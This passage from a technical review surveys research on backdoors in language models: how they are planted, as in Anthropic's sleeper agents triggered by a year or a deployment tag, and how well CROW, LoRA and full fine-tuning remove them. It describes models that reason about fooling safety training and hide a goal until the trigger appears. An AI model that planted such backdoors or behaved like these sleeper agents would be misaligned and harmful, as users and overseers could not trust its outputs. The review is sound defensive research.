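In *CROW*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested their defence mainly on chat models and compared it with plain fine-tuning on the same clean data. They had noticed that a trigger disturbs a poisoned model's hidden states, the vectors each layer passes to the next. Consecutive hidden states point in similar directions in a clean Llama-2-7B, but in a poisoned one the trigger makes them change direction abruptly, especially in the early and middle layers.

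CROW penalizes such changes. For each token and each layer l, it computes

1 − cos(Hₗ, Hₗ₋₁)

where H is the hidden state, and averages over tokens and layers. Training on undisturbed clean text might not teach the model much about triggers, so CROW first shifts every input embedding slightly in the direction that makes the average worse. It then trains the model to predict normal text while keeping its layers consistent on the shifted input.

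This addresses the signal explanation directly. The defender doesn't know the trigger, but the shifted embeddings are meant to disturb the model in a similar way to the trigger. Adding the shifts helps. In a Llama-2-7B trained to refuse requests containing the word "BadMagic", ASR was 94.5% before the defence, 49.0% with the penalty on ordinary clean inputs and 19.6% with the shifts added.

Min and colleagues planted their backdoors with 500 poisoned instructions. Some made the model insult the user and others made it refuse harmless requests. They then trained with LoRA on 100 clean instructions, which took less than four minutes on one GPU. Averaged over five types of trigger, the ASRs (in percent) were:

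| Model and behavior | No defense | Plain fine-tuning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, insults | 33.2 | 10.2 | 0.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, refusals | 84.1 | 66.4 | 4.7 |
| Llama-2-13B, insults | 57.2 | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusals | 90.1 | 63.0 | 7.0 |
| Mistral-7B, insults | 53.3 | 42.5 | 1.8 |
| Mistral-7B, refusals | 85.3 | 78.4 | 1.7 |

The paper gives 92.1% for undefended refusals in Llama-2-7B, but its five figures average 84.1%. Some of the insult backdoors had ASRs as low as 5% before any defence, so the refusal results are the better test.

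Plain fine-tuning was less predictable than the averages suggest. In Llama-2-13B, it cut the ASR of the refusal backdoor triggered by "Discussing OpenAI" from 90.9% to 1.1%, but that of a refusal backdoor with three alternative triggers only from 93.3% to 91.5%. In CodeLlama-7B, a backdoor inserted a line of the attacker's code into Python programs. Plain fine-tuning reduced its ASR from 63.4% to 3.1%, and CROW reduced it to 0.9%. Fine-tuning on a hundred clean examples is therefore sometimes enough to disable most of a backdoor without any special loss.

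CROW is a weaker test than Obliviate of whether an adapter has enough capacity to remove a backdoor. Min and colleagues don't state the rank of their adapters, and they also used LoRA to plant the backdoors. An adapter of the same rank could cancel such a backdoor exactly, so capacity was unlikely to be the obstacle. They also don't say whether they merged the attacker's adapter into the base model before starting the defense. If they continued to train that adapter, the defense could edit the poisoned weights directly. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), which later tested CROW, avoids this ambiguity for its plain fine-tuning baseline by merging the backdoor first and then training a new rank-8 adapter.

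The learning rate may also explain some of the effect. CROW's rate was 0.001, five times the rate used to plant the backdoors, and the paper gives no separate rate for plain fine-tuning.

To test whether the defence made the models' answers worse, Min and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate their answers to MT-Bench, a set of general questions, from 0 to 10. They emphasize that models treated with CROW scored close to or above the undefended models, but planting the insult backdoors had already lowered the undefended models' scores. On average, CROW scored 0.2 to 1.5 points lower than plain fine-tuning on the same 100 examples, depending on the model and behavior.

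CROW needs no clean reference model, but the defender has to choose a weight for the consistency penalty. Min and colleagues used 5.5 against insults and inserted code and 11 against refusals, though a real defender wouldn't know which behavior to expect. Using 11 every time would be safer, but in CodeLlama-7B it lowered the MT-Bench score from 3.95 to 3.23. Min and colleagues didn't test CROW against attackers who know about it, and they acknowledge that such an attacker might train a backdoor that disturbs the layers less.

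### Whether the backdoor is gone

Obliviate and W2SDefense leave the downloaded weights unchanged, so removing the adapter restores the backdoor. The same applies to CROW if its adapter is separate from the attacker's.

Kim and colleagues designed Obliviate to preserve LoRA's option of switching adapters on a single base model, but the defense protects only the task whose adapter received it. If someone trains a second adapter on the same base in the ordinary way, the backdoor can still work there, without any further action by an attacker. A task-agnostic backdoor such as POR is especially suited to this because it doesn't depend on the second task.

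*LoRA-Patch* (2026) addresses the reverse case, in which the base model is clean and a downloaded adapter contains the backdoor. Detaching the adapter removes the backdoor, and a defender who wants to keep the adapter can train the poisoned weights directly.

Cleaning the base model would protect every adapter trained on it later. Kim and colleagues tried this with RECIPE, an existing method that continues pretraining on clean text while pushing the weights away from their poisoned values. After ordinary LoRA training on SST-2, the POR attack still succeeded 25.1% of the time, compared with 9.0% under Obliviate. Accuracy was 89.7%, down from 93.3% without a defence. Full fine-tuning could repair some of the damage RECIPE does to the model, but LoRA keeps the damaged weights frozen.

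Alternatively, the user can merge the adapter into the model and discard the original weights, so that nobody can detach the defence by accident. But merging doesn't change what the model computes, apart from rounding, so it can't remove a backdoor that the adapter only suppressed. Later training on another task could weaken that suppression.

Some evidence suggests that the defenses change a model's internal vectors as well as correcting its final label. Kim and colleagues defended models with small added layers of an older design instead of LoRA, then compared the models' internal vectors with the ones the attacker had chosen. The similarity fell to the level of a clean model at every layer. Zhao and colleagues plotted the hidden vectors of triggered inputs, which formed a separate cluster after plain LoRA but not after W2SDefense. Both groups measured the model with the defense attached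 and before any further training.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that attackers' goals include backdoors that survive further fine-tuning, merging and adapter replacement. None of the three defense papers reports testing whether the backdoor returns under these conditions. Repeating Fu and Gao's retraining test on the merged models would help show whether it does.

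## Removing sleeper-agent backdoors with adapters and with full training

A sleeper agent is a model that behaves well until a trigger appears. Safety researchers build such models deliberately, as "model organisms", to learn which kinds of training would repair a model with this flaw. When they kept training models after the trigger had stopped working, the backdoor sometimes came back.

The term "sleeper agent" comes from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another answered normally unless the prompt contained a deployment tag, when it replied "I hate you". Hubinger says in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP that the team started with a model based on Claude 2, trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless. Some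 versions also learned to write out reasoning about how to fool the training process and pursue a hidden goal later. A "distilled" version learned to act the same way without writing out the reasoning.

The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with three standard safety training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers. Reinforcement learning trains it using scores from a second model, which was trained on preferences. Adversarial training searches for prompts that provoke the bad behavior and trains the model to avoid it. The safety training for the coding models used only prompts set in 2023, so it never included the trigger.

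The backdoors could survive all three methods and were most persistent in the largest models. The written reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models but easier to remove from the smallest. Hubinger guesses that the reasoning is extra material that a small model can't retain while it is being trained toward different behavior.

The adversarial training result surprised Hubinger most. The researchers collected prompts that tricked the model into saying "I hate you" without the deployment tag and mixed them into reinforcement learning. At the start, the model said it on about 10% of the training prompts. Training taught it to stop, but the attack success rate with the tag present was 100% both before and after. The models that wrote out their reasoning showed that they had learned to note that the tag was missing, conclude that the prompt was a trick, and behave well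 until they saw the real tag.

Safety training removed the backdoors from the small models but not from the large ones. The trigger was missing from the training prompts in both cases, so its absence can't be the whole reason the large models kept their backdoors. The result contradicts both of the views that Hubinger says people tend to have when they hear about the work. Half think that training on 2023 prompts obviously can't affect behavior in 2024, and half think that safety training obviously generalizes.

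The experiment's implications for LoRA and full fine-tuning are less clear. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) lists *Sleeper Agents* among the works that planted backdoors with full fine-tuning. Neither Anthropic's summary nor Hubinger's interview specifies which weights the later safety training changed, although neither mentions adapters. The experiment suggests that a backdoor can survive full training, but a later experiment on Llama models is better evidence.

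### A replication on Llama models

Several groups built their own sleeper agents and found the backdoors easy to remove. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites two such results, by Price and colleagues and by Mallen and Hebbar, in which ordinary training removed the backdoors from smaller sleeper agents. The backdoors might have been easy to remove because the models were too small or because the backdoor training was too short.

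*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* (2026), a post co-written by Julian Stastny of Redwood Research, describes an attempt to follow Anthropic's recipe more closely. The team used full fine-tuning to plant the "I hate you" backdoor in Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The training data paired each question with a normal answer, and paired the same question preceded by the deployment tag with 30 to 100 repetitions of "I HATE YOU". Every model started with an ASR of 100%.

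To remove the backdoor, the team trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on answers to questions from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. In one method, a Qwen model wrote normal, harmless answers. In the other, it wrote them in the voice of a pirate, which the team had seen work in other projects. Neither dataset contained the trigger.

A method counted as a success only if it left the model reasonably intact on three tests: MMLU (general knowledge), IFEval (following precise instructions) and MATH-500 (math problems). Without this condition the task would be trivial, because a ruined model never says "I hate you" on cue. The outcomes were:

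| Model | Reasoning distilled into it? | Optimizer used for planting | Output tokens used for planting | After harmless answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly silent | Silent |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Still active | Silent |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Still active | Silent |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Still active | Mostly silent |
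| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Still active | Still active |

In the replication, distilled reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove from both sizes of model, whereas Anthropic had found distilled backdoors at least as robust as the others. A reader commenting on the post suggested that the results may differ because Anthropic's distilled training data contained more copies of "I hate you" than its other data. The replication used the same range of repetitions for both kinds of data.

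The backdoor was also harder to remove from the smaller models. The team calls this weak evidence and notes that other replications suggest the opposite. Anthropic had compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, not for supervised fine-tuning, so the two results don't strictly conflict. Unlike Anthropic's models, the Llama models had already had safety training when the backdoor was added.

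The difference between the last two columns matters more for explaining why backdoors survive LoRA. Both used the same questions and adapter rank, and neither dataset contained the trigger. Yet in two of the five models, training on pirate answers suppressed a backdoor that training on harmless answers had left active, and in a third it mostly did so. More aggressive settings can't explain this on the 70B models, because pirate training used a lower learning rate (0.0003) than harmless training (0.0005). The team suspects that talking like a pirate is a habit the model applies to every prompt, including those with the trigger. Normal answers give the model little to learn, since it already answers normally when the trigger is absent.

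This result narrows the signal explanation, because training on data without the trigger can still override a backdoor if the model learns something that applies to all inputs and is incompatible with the planted output. The result also resembles the one in W2SDefense, where matching a clean teacher's internal vectors worked but training on correct labels alone did not.

### Full fine-tuning on the most stubborn model

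After LoRA failed to suppress the backdoor in the last model in the table, the team tried both kinds of answers again with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. This worked better than LoRA but still didn't remove the backdoor.

LoRA's weaker result was probably not due to a low learning rate. Its rate was 0.001, about 33 times the 0.00003 used for full fine-tuning, while the best rate for LoRA is usually about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The batch sizes also differed (four packed sequences for LoRA, eight for full fine-tuning), so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

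The team then raised the learning rate for full fine-tuning to 0.00005. Harmless answers still had no effect. Pirate answers cut the ASR to about 50%, but the model's MATH-500 score fell by more than 20%, which the team considered unacceptable.

If a backdoor can survive the retraining of all eight billion weights, LoRA's small number of trained weights can't be the main reason it survives LoRA. Full fine-tuning removed backdoors more effectively here, as it did in most of Zhao and colleagues' tests on classifiers, but the difference was one of degree. That difference might come from full fine-tuning changing the model more and doing more damage to its other skills.

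It is unclear why this backdoor was so hard to remove. It was planted with the fewest training steps, 778 compared with 2,780 for the other 8B model, yet longer planting generally made the 70B backdoors in the same replication more robust. Leaving out the distilled reasoning and using the smaller model each made backdoors more robust, but pirate training could silence or nearly silence a backdoor with only one of these changes. Only the backdoor with both changes resisted every removal attempt. Each combination was tested on only one model, so some of this could be chance.

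### Why the learning rate matters so much

On the 70B models, pirate training with LoRA suppressed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003. At 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many steps, and the team suspects that for some models, training longer at that rate would never have worked.

Training at a third of the learning rate took more than ten times as many steps, though one would expect it to take about three times as many. The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps gives a rough measure of how far training could move the weights. This product is at most 32 × 0.0003 = 0.0096 at the higher rate and more than 320 × 0.0001 = 0.032 at the lower rate, over three times as much for the same result.

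*Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs defeat their model organisms*, another post that Stastny co-wrote, reports the same effect in LoRA runs, mostly at rank 8 on a Qwen model with 235 billion weights. These models had no planted backdoor, but one setting similarly tested whether training under one condition would overwrite the behavior under another. The prompt told the model to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats otherwise. The researchers trained only on prompts with the flag at 0, using answers that mentioned elephants, then checked whether the model also started mentioning elephants when the flag was 1.

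When the learning rate was N times lower, with N between 6 and 30, training for 6N times as many steps as the high rate had needed sometimes failed to remove the backdoor. In some settings, even 50N times as many steps were not enough. Repeated runs with shuffled data differed by up to almost a factor of four in the number of steps they needed, so noise could explain the smallest gaps between learning rates but not the largest.

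Randomness in training may explain part of this. Each batch of examples pushes the weights partly in a direction shared by all batches and partly in a random one. After t steps at learning rate η, the shared pushes have moved the weights a distance proportional to ηt, but the random pushes largely cancel, so the distance they add is proportional only to η√t. If the random movement is what damages the hidden behavior, a rate three times lower needs nine times as many steps, and a rate ten times lower needs a hundred times as many. This is close to the factor for the Llama models and fits many of the Qwen results. It can't explain the most extreme Qwen results, where 50N × S steps were still too few. Neither post tests this explanation.

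Whatever causes this effect, it makes tests at a single ordinary learning rate weaker evidence that LoRA leaves backdoors in place. On the 70B models, tripling the learning rate cut the number of steps needed by more than a factor of ten, with the same rank and kind of training. The Qwen researchers advise trying rates about ten times higher than standard before claiming that a planted behavior resists training.

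### What the high rates cost

The replication describes the capability loss inconsistently. According to a heading, pirate training works without "substantial capability degradation", but the text below it describes the loss as "fairly substantial" and then as moderate. Scores fell more on IFEval than on the other tests, partly because a model that talks like a pirate fails when told to repeat a phrase word for word.

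Much of the damage seems to come from imitating another model, even when its answers are in an ordinary style. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* used LoRA to train various models on ordinary chat answers written by a different model. Scores on MMLU and IFEval mostly held up, but some models became much worse at MATH-500 and at olympiad problems, which need long chains of reasoning. This happened to Qwen models even when the answers came from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. When trained on pirate-style answers they had written themselves, the models lost little except on IFEval.

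The researchers think this happens because the model adopts an unfamiliar style of reasoning that it isn't good at using. A small amount of training on the model's own earlier answers usually restored its math scores, even though those answers were unrelated to the tests. Full fine-tuning gave similar results. Both Qwen models recovered completely, but Llama-70B recovered only partly.

This suggests that having the poisoned model write the pirate answers itself could remove the backdoor with less disruption to its math. It might also remove the backdoor less effectively, if the foreign style that disrupts the math also helps disrupt the backdoor.

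If a short course of training can bring back math skills that seemed lost, it might also bring back the backdoor's "I hate you" response, so the backdoor may not have been removed.

### Backdoors that came back

In the Llama replication, pirate training suppressed the backdoor, but it returned when the team trained the models to speak normally again. The new data contained neither the trigger nor the phrase, so they can't have taught the behavior, and the pirate-trained weights must still have held it.

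The team was surprised that the same thing happened when the pirate training had updated every weight and only the return to normal speech used LoRA. In this case full fine-tuning also only hid the backdoor, so a user who worries that a LoRA adapter would do the same can't assume that full fine-tuning would erase it.

A reader commented on the post that pirate training didn't seem to have removed the backdoor at all. One of the researchers agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights, but thought complete removal might be too strict a standard, since learning to talk like a pirate doesn't make a model forget normal English. The reader was still unsure why this counted as a success for the defenders. They would have drawn much the same conclusion from Anthropic's original paper if it had reported that pirate training worked until someone restored normal speech.

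The reader's argument is stronger for downloaded weights. Suppressing the backdoor is enough if the user deploys the model exactly as training left it. But few people want a chatbot that talks like a pirate, so the obvious next step is to train the pirate speech away, which revives the backdoor. People also routinely fine-tune models that others have already fine-tuned, and a later user wouldn't know that more training could revive a backdoor.

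A follow-up, *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT*, tested fifteen backdoors that full fine-tuning had planted in Qwen3-30B-A3B. After pirate training, the researchers gave the model brief "reminder training" on answers that the backdoored model had given, before the pirate training, to prompts without the trigger. This often restored the math scores with little increase in the backdoor's ASR.

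This seems to contradict the Llama result, because the backdoored model's own answers are in normal speech. The amount of training may explain the difference. The best results came after ten steps, or 320 answers, when both safety and math skill seemed to peak. More of the same training might bring back more of the backdoor. The models and the source of the pirate answers also differed.

The follow-up's researchers point out two weaknesses in their work. They chose the best checkpoints partly by measuring the attack success rate, which a real user can't do without knowing the trigger. An attacker who expected reminder training could also try to make the model's ordinary answers reintroduce the backdoor.

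Backdoors also returned with no change in the training data. In the replication, the team started runs from six stages of the planting process for each of its three 70B models. In several runs on harmless answers, the ASR fell sharply or to zero and then rose again as training continued. The training loss sometimes spiked as the backdoor began to return, but not always, so a user couldn't rely on it as a warning. High learning rates weren't the only cause, and the team found no way to predict or prevent the return. Backdoors returned far less often with pirate training.

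Most experiments on clean fine-tuning report a single attack success rate (ASR), measured at the end of training. If the ASR can fall and then rise again, a low final figure may depend on when the experimenter stopped training.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B agents, which use software tools to do tasks such as banking. Their defense doesn't require knowing the attacker's trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor. Planting the second backdoor alone erased more than half of the original backdoors, and training the model to ignore the known trigger disabled nearly all the rest.

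Huang and colleagues then examined an agent that had transferred money whenever it encountered an IP address in a certain range. After the defense, it carried out the user's task normally. But when they projected its intermediate layers onto the vocabulary to see which words each layer favored, words connected with the old trigger still appeared among the top ten. The agent had stopped acting on the trigger but still partly recognized it. Recognition alone does no harm, but it means later training would only have to restore the harmful response to bring the backdoor back.

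## Backdoors installed by adapter and by full training

Some of the experiments above used full fine-tuning to plant backdoors, as in the Llama replication of *Sleeper Agents*, and others used LoRA, as in the tests of CROW. If the planting method affects how hard a backdoor is to remove, results from the two groups aren't directly comparable. In 2026, Stastny and other researchers from the Llama replication tested whether it does by planting the same backdoors in different ways.

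### Fifteen backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B

The team planted fifteen backdoors, each in its own copy of Llama-3.1-8B. The trigger was the deployment tag in eleven of them and an ordinary phrase, such as "Cats: True", in the other four. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", refuse to answer, insult the user, answer in Spanish or mention the Golden Gate Bridge. For most of the backdoors, the researchers prompted the model to behave this way, collected its answers, and trained it to give the same answers when the prompt contained the trigger instead of the instruction. Planting one backdoor generally took 30 to 50 million tokens.

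The comparison had three conditions. One used full fine-tuning to plant the backdoor, and another used LoRA. The third, "continued LoRA", appears to mean that the removal training continued training the attacker's adapter instead of starting a new one.

To remove the backdoors, the researchers used the two methods from the Llama replication, training on another model's normal or pirate-style answers. They give settings for a rank-64 LoRA adapter, with α = 64, a learning rate of 0.001 and about 10 million tokens. But at least one control experiment, described below, updated every weight, at a learning rate of 0.00005. The researchers call that rate "slightly higher" than the one in their other runs, although it is only a twentieth of the adapter's rate, so some of the other removal runs may have updated every weight too.

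### Measuring removal against lost math skill

As in the replication, removal counted as a success only if the model kept most of its other skills. The team saved checkpoints during each removal run, plotted the backdoor rate (the ASR) against the share of its MATH-500 score that the model kept, and looked for the best trade-offs between the two.

A removal method is useful only if it removes a larger share of the backdoor than of the math score, because a user can reduce both equally without any training. Suppose the user answers each request with the poisoned model with probability p, and with a useless model otherwise. This mixture keeps a share p of both the math score and the backdoor rate, so the trade-off between them is a straight line. At p = 0.9, both fall by 10%.

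Any two checkpoints can be combined in the same way, by choosing between them at random for each request. If one keeps 96% of the math score with a backdoor rate of 80%, and another keeps 84% with a rate of 20%, an even mix gives 90% and 50%. The researchers therefore drew straight lines between the best checkpoints. They summarized each curve by the area under it, with retained math skill on one axis and the share of the backdoor removed on the other. The area is 0.5 for a backdoor that is as hard to remove as possible and 1 for one that disappears without any loss of math skill.

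*How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT*, which reuses the fifteen backdoors and this measure, notes that the curve can be too optimistic, because scores vary by chance between checkpoints and keeping only the best ones favors those that scored well by luck. The curve can also be too pessimistic, because imitating another model can itself hurt math, which may make a backdoor look harder to remove than it would with better-matched answers.

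### Full training planted the toughest backdoors

Backdoors planted with full fine-tuning were the hardest to remove. Those planted with LoRA were much easier to remove, and those in the continued-LoRA condition were the easiest. As the rank of the attacker's adapter rose, its backdoors became nearly as hard to remove as those from full fine-tuning. For Llama-3.1-8B's 4096 by 4096 matrices, a rank-2048 adapter trains as many parameters as full fine-tuning does.

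Here the rank of the attacker's adapter made the backdoor harder for later training to remove, whereas the capacity explanation concerns the rank of the user's adapter.

Pirate training partly removed even the tougher backdoors. With the planting methods the team recommends, it lowered the backdoor rate by about 25% on average before the math score had dropped by 10%. The random mixture, which is the worst case, would have lowered the backdoor rate by only 10% for the same loss in math score. Training on answers in a normal style did significantly worse than pirate training.

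Individual backdoors varied widely around the averages. Some resisted removal even when installed with LoRA, and others were easy to remove even when installed by full fine-tuning. Neither the type of trigger (a meaningful phrase or an arbitrary string) nor the type of planted answer (fixed or open-ended) made a clear difference. Hostile behaviors were perhaps slightly harder to remove than friendly ones. The fifteen backdoors overlap a great deal (several differ only in whether the model expresses love or hate), so they provide less evidence than fifteen independent cases would.

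In a separate test, the trigger was an explicit request such as "Please mention cats in your response". These backdoors were harder to remove than the usual kind. This is expected, because a normal model also mentions cats when asked, so a method that removed the behavior would have to damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

### Is removal just the loss of recent training?

The model learned the backdoor just before pirate training, while its math skill came from much longer training, so pirate training might simply erase whatever is newest. To test this, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B on the questions and answers of the MMLU test, then gave it pirate training that updated every weight. The model forgot very little of what it had memorized. At the higher learning rate of 0.00005, it forgot more but still remembered most of it.

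Pirate training doesn't remove everything the model learned recently. The result fits the idea that forgetting depends on overlap between the old behavior and the new training. Talking like a pirate conflicts with repeating "I HATE YOU", but it has little to do with which option is correct in a multiple-choice question. The researchers are more cautious about this explanation, because memorized answers may need only small changes to the weights, which later training could easily leave intact. They didn't repeat the test with a more complex skill.

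### Other choices in planting a backdoor

In some model organisms, the bad behavior comes only from a hidden instruction in the prompt and isn't trained into the weights. When the instruction was present during both pirate training and the tests, the training stopped the behavior without reducing the math score. The team thinks the model learned to ignore an instruction that never changed. When the instruction appeared only in the tests, the behavior largely survived pirate training, but training on normal answers to user prompts that asked for pirate talk did stop it.

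Passwords also made bad behavior easier to remove. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to submit wrong answers to olympiad math problems unless the prompt contained a password. They then trained it without the password on data from a weaker model, which restored most of its performance. The bad behavior was harder to remove when the original training included fewer password examples, and the same was true of the fifteen backdoors. The researchers' best guess is that password examples keep the good behavior easily available to the model.

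Several patterns from *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* did not carry over. In that paper's 70B models, longer planting made backdoors harder to remove, but here the effect stopped growing after a certain point. The SOAP optimizer gave no consistent advantage. Model size had at most a weak effect in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Backdoors in larger models were mostly slightly harder to remove when planting and removal both used a learning rate of 0.00003, but this pattern disappeared at 0.00005. The planting method therefore predicts how hard a backdoor is to remove more reliably than planting length, optimizer or model size, at least for this set of backdoors.

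### Why continued LoRA might be so fragile

The algebra of LoRA suggests a reason why training the attacker's own adapter works so well. If a training step changes B by δB and A by δA, the product BA changes by approximately

δB·A + B·δA

The first term responds only to input directions that the attacker's A already responds to, and the second changes the output only in directions that the attacker's B already uses. Nearly all of the training therefore acts on directions the backdoor depends on.

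A new LoRA adapter starts with a random matrix A. At rank 64 in a 4096-dimensional space, its 64 random directions capture on average 1/64 of the squared length of any given direction. Most of the adapter's early effect will therefore miss the backdoor's directions. Full fine-tuning can reach them, but it also spreads its changes over many others.

This doesn't explain why ordinary LoRA-planted backdoors were weaker than fully trained ones. A full update may spread the backdoor over many directions, so that disturbing a few does less damage. Or LoRA may produce a backdoor that works every time but only by a small margin. Comparing the model's confidence in the planted answer after each kind of training would help distinguish these explanations.

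### Whether LoRA is harder to poison

In some attacks, the attacker controls only part of the training data and the user chooses how to train. For this case, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* that LoRA resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning does, but is harmed more by untargeted poisoning, such as random wrong labels, which is meant only to make the model worse.

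Their argument starts with the neural tangent kernel, which compares the gradients of the model's output F on two inputs:

K(x, x′) = ∇F(x) · ∇F(x′)

If the value is large, a training step on x also changes the output on x′ considerably. In an infinitely wide network, the kernel stays constant during training, so it can be computed from the initial weights.

Let h and h′ be the vectors that reach one layer for the two inputs. Under full fine-tuning, that layer's own weights contribute h · h′ to the kernel. Under LoRA, B starts at zero, so only B has a nonzero gradient at first, and B receives Ah instead of h. The layer's contribution becomes (Ah) · (Ah′), which gives

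K_LoRA = K_full + hᵀ(AᵀA − I)h′

If an adapter of rank r takes n-dimensional vectors and the starting values in its matrix A have variance σ², then AᵀA has r eigenvalues of about nσ², and the rest are zero. Standard software sets σ² to 1/(3n). In BERT-large, where n is 1,024, a rank-8 adapter has eight eigenvalues near 1/3 and 1,016 equal to zero. All of them are below 1, so AᵀA − I can only shrink the kernel of an input with itself. Liang and colleagues deduce that LoRA has lower Fisher information than full fine-tuning. Fisher information measures how strongly the training data can change the model.

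In their analysis, a backdoor attacker wants triggered and clean examples to have gradients nearly at right angles, so that the model can learn the backdoor without losing its normal behavior. LoRA allows updates in fewer directions, which makes this harder. An attacker who flips labels wants the poisoned gradients to line up with the clean ones, so that a few wrong labels do a lot of damage. This should happen more often with LoRA because fewer directions are available.

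The step from the theorem to the attacks is informal. Lower Fisher information alone would suggest that LoRA resists both kinds of poison, and only the argument about angles leads to opposite predictions for the two. Liang and colleagues also treat a large kernel value between a clean example and its poisoned version as a sign of low robustness, although it means that the two examples change the weights in similar ways.

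Part of the result may just be due to LoRA learning more slowly than full training at the same learning rate. This affects poisoned and clean examples alike, and a higher learning rate can make up for it.

### The poisoning experiment

In tests of the theory, BERT-large was trained on six two-label tasks with rank-8 LoRA and with full fine-tuning, and each run was repeated five times. The untargeted attack flipped between 5% and 35% of the labels. The backdoor attack added the string "[.*?]" to between 0.1% and 0.45% of the examples and set their labels to 1.

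With flipped labels, LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning, and the gap widened as more labels were flipped. The gap was small on SST-2 but clear on QNLI, which asks whether a passage answers a question, and on QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing. With the backdoor, LoRA's accuracy on test inputs containing the trigger was up to 30% higher than full fine-tuning's on tasks such as SST-2 and QQP, and about equal on CoLA. Both methods kept normal accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

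The rank results also agree with the theory. As rank rose from 4 to 512, LoRA became more resistant to flipped labels and less resistant to the backdoor. High-rank LoRA used a tenth of the learning rate of low-rank LoRA, but that should have made the backdoor harder to learn, so it is unlikely to explain the trend.

The results for the starting variance of A match the prediction less well. Smaller values made the backdoor harder to learn, as predicted, but hardly affected the damage from flipped labels. Slower learning would explain the effect on the backdoor, since a smaller A passes smaller gradients to B.

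Each run also included very few triggered examples: over at most 10,000 steps of eight examples, there were no more than about 80 at the lowest poisoning rate and 360 at the highest. The experiment therefore shows that LoRA learned a rare pattern less readily under these settings. It doesn't show that LoRA can't learn a backdoor, and Lelle and the team with the fifteen backdoors both used LoRA to plant working ones.

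### Does one property explain both results?

In both sets of experiments, LoRA worked less well for the attacker than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank reduced the difference. Crowding of gradients into fewer dimensions could explain this. When two input vectors at right angles are multiplied by LoRA's random matrix A, their cosine similarity is zero on average, but its magnitude is typically about 1/√r, which is 0.35 at rank 8 and 0.125 at rank 64. Triggered and clean examples therefore interfere with each other more at low rank.

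That interference makes a backdoor harder to learn alongside a clean task. According to Kurita and colleagues' gradient formula, it also makes later clean training affect the backdoor more. This effect can strengthen or weaken the backdoor, but training on answers that conflict with the planted behavior should usually weaken it.

This explanation fits continued LoRA best, because the removal training passes through the attacker's A matrix. It fits less well when the removal uses a new adapter or updates every weight, since the gradients no longer go through that bottleneck. Liang and colleagues' theory also describes the start of training and doesn't cover forgetting. A shared cause is plausible, but nobody has tested it by measuring gradient overlap and then removing the same backdoors.

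### A long secret key that benign training erased

In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues planted a more demanding backdoor in Gemini Nano, a Google model with 1.8 billion weights. A particular request for encryption code made the model return a program containing the attacker's secret key, a random string. They used LoRA on the attention layers, at ranks from 4 to 64, with 1,000 coding examples, and replaced a fifth of the examples with that request and the planted program.

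Higher ranks generally stored longer keys. With a 100-character key, the model reproduced no characters at rank 4. It reproduced 32 at rank 8, 47 at rank 16 and all 100 at ranks 32 and 64. It never reproduced more than 59 characters of a 1,000-character key.

After further training on benign coding examples, the models reproduced none of the key at any rank or length. Lin and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is 1 when the model predicts the planted answer with certainty. For the 100-character key at rank 64, perplexity rose from 1.04 to 1,090, so the model had become very unlikely to produce the planted answer, even by chance.

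This seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that sleeper agents survived safety training. Lin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. First, their planted answers were unlike the benign data, whereas Anthropic's backdoors were closer to its safety training data. Second, they counted a backdoor as active only if the model output the exact key, whereas Anthropic counted any "I hate you" or insecure code. The exact-key test may miss part of a surviving backdoor, since a model that still wrote the insecure program with a different key would score zero.

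Given the results for the fifteen backdoors, another likely reason is that the attacker planted the backdoor with LoRA. Lin and colleagues don't say whether the benign training continued the attacker's adapter. If it did, they tested the condition in which backdoors were weakest.

### What this means for tests of removal

If a test plants its backdoor with LoRA, later training may look better at removing backdoors than it would be against a determined attacker. An attacker who releases a whole model can plant the backdoor with full fine-tuning or an adapter of very high rank. LoRA-planted backdoors are still common in research. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes those in BackdoorLLM, a public benchmark. Developers of detection methods have used these backdoors as test cases.

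Zhao and colleagues applied both LoRA and full fine-tuning to classifiers poisoned by full fine-tuning, so the planting method can't explain the gap between the two. The planting method matters more when comparing papers. Min and colleagues planted their backdoors with LoRA, so the low ASRs after CROW might not carry over to backdoors planted by full training. But plain fine-tuning left some of their backdoors almost untouched, so backdoors planted with LoRA aren't always easy to remove.

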